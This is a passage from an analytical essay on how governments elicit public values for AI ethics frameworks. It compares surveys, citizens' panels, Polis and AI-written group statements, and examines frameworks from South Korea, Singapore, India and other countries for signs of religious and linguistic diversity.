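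It is also hard to tell whether the ratings reflect people's values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons that PRISM's participants gave after conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% accuracy. People don't always state their reasons fully, so values may have mattered more often than this. Still, a drafter can't safely infer that someone who prefers one answer about abortion to another shares its moral outlook, since she may have preferred it because it was shorter.

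Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, dealt with both problems by writing the values into the answers. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, and everyone who saw a given prompt saw the same answers to it. For example, a user might tell the chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer offers the comfort of faith, another says that healing takes time, a third balances the two, and the fourth is an ordinary reply from a language model.

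Most of the prompts concerned two contrasts that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey: religion and tradition against secular reasoning, and physical and economic security against self-expression. In all five countries, the largest group was near the middle, and substantial numbers of people leaned toward each combination of the two contrasts. People differed widely but didn't split into two camps, which gives some hope that they could agree on a text.

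The spread probably overstates the real disagreement, though. If the survey divided its prompts evenly, each participant's position on either contrast depended on about seven choices, or fewer if she sometimes picked the ordinary reply, because the main analysis left those choices out. Someone who chose at random could easily look religious or secular. Zhang and colleagues also designed the answers to bring out differences, so the results show that people disagree when they have a reason to, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

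The 21 language models tested varied much less than people did. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular reasoning and self-expression, a range that matched only 41% of people's preferences. A country that imports its chatbots may therefore get a product that suits some citizens much better than others, even if its ethics framework includes a commitment to inclusiveness.

Zhang and colleagues also released a dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how people disagree about the same prompt.

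### Attitudes by group, and the people who are missing

Opinion surveys that report results by group are more relevant to the decisions that governments regulate than chatbot preferences are. In a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, 39% of the UK public was concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people.

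This disagreement is about a particular use of AI and does not necessarily come from different values. A Black Londoner and her white neighbor may care equally about safety and fairness, but she has more reason to expect that the camera will pick out the wrong person or that the police will stop her. A survey of abstract values would not have shown this difference. Comparable figures by religion or language seem to be scarce, which is a serious gap for countries such as India and Indonesia.

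The datasets also leave out different people.

| Data | What they mainly measure | Gaps in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Importance of values, and opinions on moral questions | Too few members of small minorities to analyze separately |
| Moral Machine | Choices in cases | People who were older, offline or not curious about the game |
| PRISM | Preferred answers in cases | Only 1% of comparisons are not in English |
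| The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues | Preferred answers that differ in values | India took part only in Hindi and English, and the sample matched the population by race only in the United States |
| The four-country study by Yao and colleagues | Rankings of values in cases | Not fully representative, and only Asian countries |

Tamil speakers who know neither Hindi nor English could not have taken part in the Indian survey, although Tamil has tens of millions of speakers. For smaller groups, even a representative sample includes too few people to measure their views precisely. A sample of 3,000 people will include about 15 members of a community that makes up 0.5% of the population. If eight of them oppose something, the true share of the community that opposes it could be anywhere from about 28% to 79%. Getting within ten points takes about 100 members, so researchers have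 to seek them out deliberately. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty would add that researchers need the community's agreement and that the community should control the answers.

Having a chatbot answer for people missing from a survey is much cheaper than surveying them, and Yao and colleagues tested how well it works. The simulated communities had a narrower range of values than the real ones. In Singapore, the simulations matched the views of the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities more closely than those of smaller groups such as Eurasians, who are already the hardest to find in an ordinary survey.

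## Whether public consultation finds shared values or creates them

A government that wants its framework to reflect what citizens think has to ask them and turn their answers into a text. Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what values the public holds, from an opinion poll to a citizens' assembly. Most of these procedures end with a list of shared values, and it can be hard to tell whether people shared those values before they were consulted.

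If a consultation would have produced seven shared principles whatever people thought, those principles aren't evidence that people agreed. It therefore helps to ask whether the procedure could have ended without a list.

Creating a shared value isn't always a fault in a consultation. Many people have never thought about AI in hospitals, so they have no settled view to find. A weekend with doctors and patients might help them form a good one. Agreement is more worrying when it comes from the consultation's rules, because those rules determine who can answer, which questions they are asked and which answers the organizers drop.

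### Written comments on South Korea's principles

In a written consultation, the government publishes a draft and anyone who hears about it can comment. South Korea held one for its 2026 AI ethics principles. Digital Today reports that the science ministry and a state research institute began with experts in technology, law and philosophy. A committee of nine advised on the direction and a working group of eight wrote the draft, with seven meetings between December 2025 and April 2026. The public could then comment from 29 May to 8 July through a feedback page on an AI ethics website, according to Asia Business Daily's *Draft of National AI Ethics Principles Unveiled*.

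Officials sought agreement from the start. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said the country needed standards that citizens, industry, academia and civil society could all agree on and would at minimum have to uphold (Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026)). This is a sensible goal for a voluntary text, but officials who pursue it will tend to cut or soften whatever a large group opposes, so the result will look like a consensus even if people disagree about a great deal.

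The 116 written comments on the first draft amounted to about one for every 450,000 people in the country. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) reports a total of 153 opinions from industry, civil society, academia and the public over the whole process. The commenters were self-selected. Even if they had matched the population exactly, a community that makes up 0.5% of the country would have sent fewer than one of the 116 written comments.

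The list of values and principles changed between May and August.

| | First draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Human dignity; common good; trustworthiness of technology | Human dignity; common good; sustainability |
| Principles | Human autonomy; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; sustainability; safety; transparency | Human-centeredness; privacy; fairness and inclusiveness; accountability; safety; reliability; transparency |

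Most of the changes rearranged existing items. Sustainability moved up to become a value, and reliability, which is close to the old value of trustworthiness, became a principle. Only accountability, which the ministry added after the comments, had no counterpart in the first draft.

However, accountability was already one of the ten requirements in South Korea's 2020 standards, according to Asia Business Daily, so the commenters restored something that the experts had dropped. This shows that written comments can catch a mistake, but it is weak evidence about what Koreans value, because hardly anyone would object to accountability as a heading. The 2020 list also had separate requirements on respect for diversity and on solidarity, and neither has its own heading in the 2026 text.

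*정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개* (김, 2026) describes a public debate in Seoul on 14 August where people made more pointed suggestions. Hong Yoon-hee, who chairs the nonprofit Muui, thought the draft principles did more than before to treat disabled people and minorities as citizens with rights. But she said the Korean word for "inclusiveness" could sound as if the majority were doing them a favor, and she suggested using another word or naming "accessibility" as a principle. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety work at the internet company Kakao, objected to asking companies to disclose their training data because lawmakers had not yet settled that question.

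South Korea's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026) is dated 21 August, a week after the debate. The heading is still "fairness and inclusiveness", although the explanatory notes label one of its clauses "accessibility". The transparency principle does not mention training data. Under the notes, suppliers should give the source of any protected material they use in training, but the notes begin with a warning against reading them as adding new duties. It isn't clear from the text whether Hong or Kakao changed anything. A ministry can remove that doubt by publishing a reply to each comment.

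The wording of the duties shows where the drafters were most cautious. Eight of the 20 duties ask people only to make an effort, including all three under fairness and inclusiveness but none under privacy or safety. The notes give one reason for this, which is that nobody can remove bias completely. Soft wording also makes the clause easier to accept for people who disagree about what fairness requires.

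Unlike many frameworks, the text states that values and principles may conflict, that it does not rank them in advance, and that the people involved should look for a balance together in each situation. Berlin would probably have approved of this approach. A drafter who wants a minimum standard for everyone also has a practical reason to avoid a ranking, because it is the part people are most likely to fight over.

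Experts and campaigners mostly criticized the principles for being too thin. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that they carry no sanctions, and told Lee that industries and companies should write concrete codes of their own. He did not want the government to put that detail in the principles, because ethical questions differ so much between systems that one prescriptive list would be less useful. Lee Ji-eun, of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, wanted clearer procedures for objecting and getting redress. Kim Hyun-joo, of a software industry association, told the August debate that small companies need a detailed guide and somewhere to ask questions.

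Companies and civil society also expect different things from the text. The Financial News editorial *AI Ethics Announcement* (2026) reports that companies fear the principles could grow into detailed regulation, while civil society wants people affected by AI to have recognized rights. Both cautiously welcomed the draft, but they may have agreed mainly to postpone the argument, a risk Stix and Maas warned about.

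This consultation probably could not have reported that Koreans lacked shared values. Experts had chosen the first set of headings, and on the day of the debate the ministry was already planning to publish a final text that month (최). More comments would not have helped much. India received more than 2,500 submissions on its governance guidelines, but even that many don't show what the people who stayed silent think. A small community can also send excellent comments and see little result, as Māori researchers did with New Zealand's Algorithm Charter.

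### What a survey question can add

An opinion survey avoids self-selection because researchers choose the sample. Everyone answers the same fixed questions, and officials turn the percentages into text. A survey can also easily report disagreement, such as an even split on a question.

People often answer questions about things they have never considered. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. An official who asks whether "algorithmic accountability" should be a national value will also get some answers from people who had no opinion before they were asked.

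The wording of a question can also change which values a consultation finds. In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked Americans about public speeches against democracy, and Donald Rugg published the results in 1941. When asked whether the country should *allow* such speeches, 62% said no, but when asked whether it should *forbid* them, only 46% said yes. A ministry consulting the public on police face recognition could likewise find different national values depending on which verb it used.

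Surveys about values can also overstate agreement, because people can call everything important. Suppose 1,000 people all rate privacy and medical progress as "very important". Researchers then ask whether a hospital may train an AI system on old records without consent, and 500 say yes. A ministry that asks only the first question will almost always find a consensus, even when people disagree about what to do when those values conflict.

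Forcing people to choose isn't a complete solution either, as the Moral Machine showed by leaving out the option of equal treatment. A good survey would ask about a conflict, offer "treat them the same" and "I don't know" as answers, and report how many people chose them.

A survey can miss the views of small communities because it includes too few of their members or because someone from the majority wrote the questions. If the survey has no question about who owns recordings of elders, the results won't include a Māori view on that, however many Māori take part.

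### Belgium's citizens' panel

A citizens' assembly gives people time to learn. Organizers draw members by lot, usually with quotas for age, sex, education and region, and pay them to meet over several days. Members hear from experts, discuss the question in small groups, write recommendations and vote on them.

Belgium held a panel on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends to discuss how the EU should deal with AI. Belgium has three official languages, so interpreters helped Dutch and French speakers deliberate together.

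Seating Dutch and French speakers together in Belgium was probably better than giving each language its own discussion. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had people in two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. The groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and those from conservative Colorado Springs more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before, even when they gave their views privately. Separate Dutch and French tables might have produced two firm positions that hardly existed when people arrived.

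Belgian experiments support the same conclusion. Didier Caluwaerts and Kris Deschouwer compared discussions in Dutch-speaking, French-speaking, and mixed groups. The quality of discussion was higher in the mixed groups, despite the language barrier.

Well-run discussion among people who disagree can narrow their differences. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a deliberative poll, in which people answer the same survey before and after discussing the issues with trained moderators and balanced briefing papers. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most. Some of this agreement was new, but people reached it after hearing the other side's reasons, which makes it more legitimate than agreement produced by a leading question.

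Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, distinguishes this kind of poll from a full assembly. Reber, who has collaborated with Fishkin, calls the polls valuable but says they don't let participants develop proposals together, which is much more complex and difficult. An assembly can therefore propose a principle for the framework that the ministry hadn't thought of, while a poll can only measure support for wording that someone else supplied.

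A random draw can easily leave out small communities. German speakers make up about 0.7% of Belgium's population, so their proportional share of a 60-person panel is less than one seat. If the organizers drew names without quotas, the chance of selecting no German speakers would be about two in three. Reserving one seat guarantees that a German speaker is included, but that person then has to represent all German speakers, including groups as different as farmers and teenagers.

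Voting can also shut out the views of some panel members. Suppose a panel of 60 adopts any recommendation that 70% of its members support, and six members belong to a religious minority. The other 54 can adopt a recommendation without any support from the six, who would need 36 other votes to adopt one of their own. If the panel's report included the vote on each recommendation and any dissent, the ministry would at least learn what the six thought.

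An assembly can end without agreement, because members can vote recommendations down. But after giving up three weekends, members usually want to produce a result, and so do the organizers. An easy way to finish on time is to choose wording that nobody opposes.

### How Polis maps opinions

Polis is open-source software for collecting opinions from large numbers of people online. Participants write short statements, such as "Drivers should have the same insurance whoever they work for." Other participants can agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply, which removes the reward for starting an argument. The software groups people who vote alike and shows everyone a map of the groups, so participants who want wide support have a reason to write statements that people in other groups will accept.

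Taiwan made the software well known. In 2015, vTaiwan, a consultation process run by volunteers and officials, used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants first divided into supporters and opponents of Uber. As people added statements, they found that both groups wanted many of the same things, such as proper insurance and licensed drivers, and the government later drew on these points in its rules. According to MIT Technology Review, vTaiwan had considered 26 issues by August 2018, and about 80% had led to some government action.

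Polis has a score for finding statements that appeal across groups, called group-informed consensus. It estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement and multiplies the estimates together:

$$\text{score} = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g + 1}{N_g + 2}$$

Here $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with the statement, and $N_g$ is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0% and 100% when few people have voted. If only one person in a group has voted and she agreed, the estimate is two-thirds rather than 100%.

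Suppose group A has 800 people, group B has 200, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 76% | 721/802 × 41/202 ≈ 0.18 |
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 561/802 × 141/202 ≈ 0.49 |

An ordinary vote would put statement 1 first because A is so large. The score puts statement 2 well ahead because most people in B reject statement 1. The multiplication gives B's opinion as much weight as A's, although B has a quarter of the members. This is a good way to stop a large group from describing its own preferences as everyone's.

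The score is only useful for comparing statements within one conversation, because it falls as the number of groups rises. With five groups instead of two, a statement that 70% of each group agreed with would score about 0.17, which is lower than statement 1's score.

A bigger limitation is that the groups are made up of people who vote alike, so they may not match any religious, ethnic or language community. Suppose 40 of the 800 people in group A speak a small language but vote like the rest of A on most statements. A third statement says that public chatbots should answer only in the national language. All 40 reject it, and they are the people it would harm most, but 95% of the others in A and 90% of B agree with it. The statement scores about 0.81, so it would look like the best consensus of the day.

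Organizers could fix this by asking people which communities they belong to and calculating a rate for each. But some people won't want to tell a government website their religion, for good reasons. Counting every group equally, whatever its size, can also give people an incentive to fake one. If 200 well-organized newcomers voted the same way, they might become a separate group and block any statement they disliked.

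Polis shows the statements that divide people as well as those that unite them. But a ministry that copies only the statements with the most agreement into its framework will omit the disagreement. Those statements may also be vague, since "AI should treat people fairly" would get wide agreement in almost any group.

The software also lets people agree with as many ideas as they like. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents what they wanted the area to be like in 25 years. AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit summarized the answers. Nearly 8,000 people took part, and of 3,940 ideas, 2,370 had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. This level of agreement is encouraging, but a resident could support all 2,370 ideas without deciding which to pay for first, so the result is closer to a shared wish list than to a set of priorities.

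### A public constitution for a chatbot

The best-known attempt to turn Polis votes into rules for AI is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements without enough support across the two opinion groups that had formed. They reworded the rest as instructions for training a model and called these instructions a public constitution.

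About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The researchers trained a small model on each. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on a standard test. The results showed that ordinary people could write usable rules for a model.

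The rejected statements are at least as informative as the accepted ones. One participant wanted AI to put the common good above individual preferences and rights, and another wanted it to put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement had enough support to be included. Both statements ranked values, and a rule that keeps only what both groups support will tend to remove rankings. The public constitution had wide agreement partly because the method left out some of what people disagreed about.

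A community that makes up 0.5% of Americans would have had about five members in this sample, far too few to form an opinion group. The researchers also decided how to merge similar statements and where to set the threshold, so other researchers with the same votes might have produced a noticeably different constitution.

In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project repeatedly surveyed people in dozens of countries about AI. That August, OpenAI published a comparison between its rules for its models and the judgments of about 1,000 people around the world. Where people disagreed with the rules, the company changed some and kept others. It could do this because the exercise was advisory, and a government that consults the public on an ethics framework usually keeps the same freedom.

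### Letting AI write the group's statement

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher whom Mouffe criticized. It works as follows:

1. About five people each write their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's view.
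3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses the predictions to select the best ones.
4. The participants rate these and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, and the participants choose between them.

More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points, roughly equivalent to two people changing sides for every five groups of five. The results were similar in a virtual assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the population.

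The method has one clear strength for minorities. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than its size alone would have justified.

But the system is designed to find agreement, because it chooses statements that it predicts people will endorse. The researchers also judged its success mainly by endorsement. People may endorse a statement because it resolves their disagreement or because it is vague enough to hide it. To tell the difference, researchers could give the group a concrete case afterwards and see whether its members still agree. For example, they could ask five people who endorse "AI should support doctors, not replace them" whether a clinic that has no doctor on Sundays should use AI on those days.

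Reber points out that researchers know fairly well how to evaluate a translation, but much less about how to evaluate a summary of a political debate that is supposed to reflect every opinion. A Tamil speaker will easily spot an error in a Tamil translation, but if a summary omits a small community's objection, only people who remember the objection will notice. Models may also be worst at representing the people they have the least data on, as Yao and colleagues found when they had a chatbot simulate small communities in Singapore.

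Reber thinks language models could help citizens' assemblies by translating, moderating and helping people put their views into words, but says this potential "remains largely unrealized". Reber argues that most existing platforms offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools", because participants write very briefly and hardly interact. Reber is a research director of a project developing an alternative, so this isn't a neutral view. The criticism applies well to Polis, where participants can't reply to each other, and partly to the Habermas Machine, where they criticize a text but never talk to each other.

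Governments can combine these tools with a random sample. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 volunteers to discuss online fraud. They met by video in small groups with an automated moderator, and their proposals contributed to a law that made platforms more responsible for fraudulent advertisements. In 2026, South Korea's ministry relied instead on written comments and an in-person debate.

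### When majorities contradict themselves

All these methods can also fail no matter who takes part. Suppose a ministry wants to use an AI system to check benefit claims. Everyone agrees that the ministry should use the system only if it is accurate in every language and claimants can get an effective review by a person. Three communities of equal size vote on whether each condition is met and on whether to use the system.

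| Community | Is it accurate in every language? | Is the review effective? | Should the ministry use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowland | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highland | Yes | No | No |
| Coastal | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each community is consistent, but the majority view is contradictory, because two out of three communities accept each condition and two out of three reject the system. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A ministry would conclude that the public supports the system if it consulted people only on the conditions, and that the public opposes it if it asked only about the decision. Whoever chooses the question can therefore determine the result, even if every vote is reported accurately.

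In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. On connected questions like these, no method of combining people's judgments can accept any consistent set of views, give each person equal weight, treat every question alike, and always produce a complete and consistent result.

One way to avoid the inconsistency is to count a statement as accepted by the public only if more than two-thirds of people agree with it. The three statements that clash in the example are "it is accurate", "the review is effective" and "the ministry should not use it". If more than two-thirds of people accepted each statement, fewer than a third would reject each one, so those who rejected at least one would be less than the whole public. Somebody would then have to accept all three, which contradicts the assumption that each person is consistent.

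The drawback of this rule is that it leaves the framework empty, because the three communities agree on nothing in the table. The support each statement needs also rises with the number of statements that can clash. If 50 principles could contradict each other only when taken all together, each would need more than 98% support to rule out a contradiction. High thresholds therefore make a framework more consistent partly because fewer principles meet them.

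A ministry could let people vote on the whole framework as well as on each principle. If every principle passes but the whole text fails, the drafters would know that something is wrong with the combination. People might, for example, support both transparency and privacy but dislike a text that doesn't explain which takes priority.

### How much of the consensus comes from the rules

| Method | Could it report that people disagree? | How far the rules build in agreement |
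|---|---|---|
| Written consultation | Hardly, if the headings come first | A great deal |
| Opinion survey | Yes, if the questions make people weigh one value against another | Little with such questions, a great deal with ratings of importance |
| Citizens' assembly | Yes, if proposals can fail and the report prints the votes | Somewhat, mostly through pressure to finish with a joint text |
| Polis | Yes, since it also shows the statements that divide people | Little in the map, a great deal in a text made from the top statements |
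| AI-written group statements | Only if the group can reject every draft | A great deal, because the system selects for endorsement |

These ratings are judgments about typical uses, and the details of a particular design can change them. A written consultation that started without a draft text would deserve a better rating, as would a version of the Habermas Machine that included among its drafts a statement that participants disagree and why.

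In several rows of the table, the problem arises when drafters select material for the final text. Polis and a good survey can both describe disagreement accurately, but a drafter can then leave that description out. Publishing the rejected statements alongside the adopted ones would prevent this at almost no cost, and would also give agonists much of what they want.

A government could also run the same procedure twice, for example with two panels of 60 people who get the same briefing and have no contact until both have finished. If both panels wrote a rule about human review, people probably arrived with something like it in mind, or would reach it in most fair discussions. If only one did, the rule may owe more to a persuasive member or a helpful moderator. South Korea could have tried a cheaper version by asking a second group of experts to choose headings without seeing the first group's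 list. If accountability had appeared on only one list, the ministry would have known about the gap before it asked the public.

Even with two panels, however, purely random draws would leave a 43% chance that neither included a German-speaking Belgian.

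## Whether diverse countries write different frameworks

A government may consult its citizens well and still publish much the same framework as its neighbors. If diversity affected the finished text, we would expect drafters in countries with many religions and languages to mention religion and language more often than drafters elsewhere. They might also choose different principles, or rank the same ones differently. A mention is the weakest of these signs, because a drafter can add "regardless of religion" in a few seconds, whereas a different ranking would change what people have to do.

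### Eight frameworks compared

Six of the countries below have large religious, ethnic or linguistic minorities. In the other two, South Korea and Japan, nearly everyone speaks the same language. Japan's government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2019. South Africa withdrew its 2026 draft, so the table uses the policy framework it published for comment in 2024.

| Country and text | Named source of values | Principles | Religion or language | Who took part | Main language |
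|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 2023 circular | None, though a later draft regulation names Pancasila | Nine, including intellectual property | Personal beliefs | Ministries and the public, on the draft regulation | Indonesian |
| Malaysia, 2024 guidelines | International texts | Seven, including human benefit and happiness | Neither in the headings | Officials, academics and companies | English |
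| India, 2021 principles | The constitution | Seven, including positive human values | Religion, and also caste | Experts, then public comment | English |
| South Africa, 2024 policy framework | "Cultural and human values" | Twelve pillars, some of them about skills and infrastructure | Neither in the headings | Public comment | English |
| New Zealand, 2020 charter | The Treaty of Waitangi, for one commitment | Six commitments | Neither in the headings, but a Māori perspective | Public comment, including from Māori researchers | English |
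| South Korea, 2026 principles | Three core values | Seven | Neither in the headings | Experts, written comments and a debate | Korean |
| Singapore, 2020 framework | Existing international principles | Two | Neither, but race | Mostly companies | English |
| Japan, 2019 principles | Dignity, diversity and inclusion, sustainability | Seven, including education and fair competition | Religion | Expert council, then public comment | Japanese |

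The principles show little sign of the countries' diversity. Fairness and transparency appear in almost every framework, and the more unusual principles, such as fair competition in Japan and intellectual property in Indonesia, have more to do with economic policy than with religion or language. Hardly any of these governments rank their principles, and the clearest ranking, India's "innovation over restraint", is also about economic policy.

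India's 2021 principles are the best example of why it matters what a framework mentions. They warn against AI that deepens divisions based on religion, race, caste, sex, descent, place of birth or residence, the same seven grounds on which India's constitution forbids discrimination in public jobs. If the drafters had left out caste, an auditor working from a foreign checklist might never have tested for it.

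Japan's drafters listed religion among the grounds on which AI must not discriminate, and South Korea's did the same in their 2020 standards, but Singapore's did not. Lists of protected groups are common in human rights law, so a drafter can easily include religion without having thought much about the country's believers.

New Zealand's reference to Māori seems to result more from a treaty and organized Māori advocates than from diversity itself. Australia also has Indigenous peoples, but none of its eight AI principles is about them.

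It also isn't clear which countries count as diverse. Desmet and colleagues found that South Koreans disagree about values more than Indonesians do, although Indonesia has far more languages. If disagreement about values is what matters, South Korea's framework should be among the more distinctive. Its list of principles is ordinary, but its drafters said that values may conflict and declined to rank them. They may have been responding to disagreement or just being cautious.

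### Singapore

If diversity shaped AI frameworks, we would expect to see its effect in Singapore's. The country's official languages are English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil. In the 2020 census, 31% of residents aged 15 and over were Buddhist, 19% Christian and 16% Muslim, and 20% had no religion. Most of the rest were Taoist or Hindu. The government manages these differences closely, with ethnic quotas for public housing since 1989 and a state philosophy of five Shared Values, adopted in 1991, that includes "racial and religious harmony".

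Its main AI framework mentions neither the Shared Values nor religion. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from the country's data protection commission, has two guiding principles. Organizations should make sure that AI decisions are explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric. (Even counting these takes some judgment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics/governance frameworks in Southeast Asia* says that Singapore has five principles.)

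The commission decided not to write its own principles. It thought a consistent core was emerging around the world, with "a penumbra of variation across cultures, jurisdictions and industry sectors", and that turning existing principles into practical advice would be more useful. An annex lists 12 principles from sources such as the OECD, the European Commission and an engineers' association, and companies can pick the ones they want.

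PDPC discusses differences in social norms only between countries, noting that an advertisement for gaming may be acceptable in one country and not in another. Its examples of differences within a country are about products, such as the lower risk of recommending goods in an online mall compared with automated trading. It doesn't consider that two neighbors of different faiths might react differently to the same gaming advertisement.

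The advice on language has a similar gap. The commission says companies should explain AI decisions in plain words, and suggests checking the explanations with readability formulas such as Flesch-Kincaid, which was developed for English. An explanation could get an excellent score and still be useless to a Tamil speaker who reads no English. The document's only references to language are to programming languages and to users who type "bad language" into a chatbot.

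One of its examples of fairness is the "four-fifths rule" from American employment law, which the recruitment company pymetrics uses. Under this rule, the selection rate for a protected group must be at least 80% of the majority's. If a model selects 50 of 100 qualified men, it must select at least 40 of 100 qualified women. The rule is easy to test, but someone has to decide who is qualified. Suppose the nursing college gives 75 places to lowlanders and 25 to highlanders. If we count only applicants who passed the test, both groups have a selection rate of 50%, so the college complies. If we count all 200 applicants from each group, the highlanders' rate is only a third of the lowlanders', so the college fails.

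The 38 organizations that the commission thanks for feedback include Apple, Google, Facebook and several banks, but no religious body or language association. The manual is aimed at companies, and Singapore has other laws on religious harmony, so the omission doesn't mean that officials thought religion unimportant. Singapore's example shows that a government can care a great deal about diversity and still leave most of it out of its AI framework.

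Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists the 2020 framework among Singapore's current voluntary guidelines. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government press release, a new framework for AI agents builds on the 2020 one. Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records a revision of the newer framework in May.

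Diversity is more visible in Singapore's advice on data. AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) suggests that governments work with local communities to build training datasets, for instance in languages with little text online. This is meant to help models reflect a country's "cultural and social diversity". A good Tamil dataset would probably help Tamil speakers more than a stated principle of inclusiveness.

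As far as the published accounts show, the people consulted on that text were not mainly from such communities. A draft was open for public comment from 16 January to 15 March 2024, according to National Law Review's *Singapore Publishes Generative AI Model Governance Framework* (2024). The Nation Thailand's *S’pore launches new governance framework for generative AI* reports that about 70 organizations were consulted, including Microsoft, Google and the US Department of Commerce.

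Religion appeared only when Singapore began testing AI systems for bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) comes from the same agency as the 2020 framework, since IMDA also acts as the data protection commission. IMDA asked experts from nine Asian countries which biases worried them most at home. Singapore's team chose race, religion and socio-economic status. India's chose gender, religion and caste, and South Korea's chose gender, geography and physical appearance.

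These lists differ much more than the countries' principles do. They come from only 54 experts, about six per country, so they don't measure public opinion. But they suggest that people who share a principle of fairness can still expect quite different kinds of unfairness.

### What larger studies compared

Eight texts are too few to settle much, and the larger studies mostly examine something other than diversity within a country. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* (Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, 2021) compared types of author. It recorded which of 49 principles were mentioned in each of 40 English-language guidelines from 2016 to 2019. Public bodies wrote 14 of the guidelines, expert groups 14 and private companies 12.

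| Principle | Public bodies | Experts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 86% | 93% | 83% |
| Explainability | 93% | 86% | 50% |
| Alignment with human or social values | 93% | 29% | 50% |
| Freedom | 71% | 64% | 0% |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 71% | 43% | 8% |

No company mentioned freedom, although five referred to human rights in general. The percentages for companies are rough, since a single document changes them by eight points, but a gap of 71 points is still hard to dismiss. *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* (Roche, Wall and Lewis, 2022) cites a study of 112 documents that also found clear differences between private and other authors in the range of topics covered.

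The mix of authors can therefore determine which principles look universal. Freedom appears in 19 of the 40 guidelines (48%), but in 19 of 28 (68%) if the companies' guidelines are excluded. Rudschies and colleagues warn that researchers who define core principles by counting mentions will drop some that are important but disputed, including those held by minority groups. This is a reason to look closely at who comments on a draft national framework.

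Roche and colleagues searched a much larger collection of 463 AI policies, reports and guidelines that the Council of Europe had listed by mid-2021. They looked for terms connected with the Global South (roughly, the world's poorer countries) and with underrepresented populations. A third of the documents contained none of these terms. "Global South" appeared in about 5%, and terms such as "developing countries" in 22%.

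We can learn little from these figures about whether governments write about their own religious or linguistic minorities. The search terms included "sustainable", "India" and "South Africa", so an Indian ministry could score by naming its own country, while a detailed policy on Welsh speakers might score nothing. Roche and colleagues chose the terms to study global inequality, and they show convincingly that most documents contain little about it. Researchers would need a different search to study attention to these minorities.

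Roche and colleagues also cite an analysis of South Korea's national AI ethics guidelines that found a blend of Confucian ethics, practical aims and deliberation among different groups. This is some evidence that national culture can shape a framework, but not evidence about diversity, since a drafter who draws on the majority's tradition may make the text less welcoming to everyone else.

Other research suggests that governments often leave national values out of their AI strategies. Wright (2021), in *Public Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes a study by Viscusi, Rusu and Florin, which found that governments tended to prefer words such as "efficiency" and "transparency" to words such as "democracy", even when their constitutions stressed the latter. Rudschies and colleagues found that most public guidelines mention democracy or the rule of law, so the type of document may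 matter. A ministry writing a strategy usually wants investment, while a committee writing guidelines has been asked to consider ethics.

### Where drafters copied

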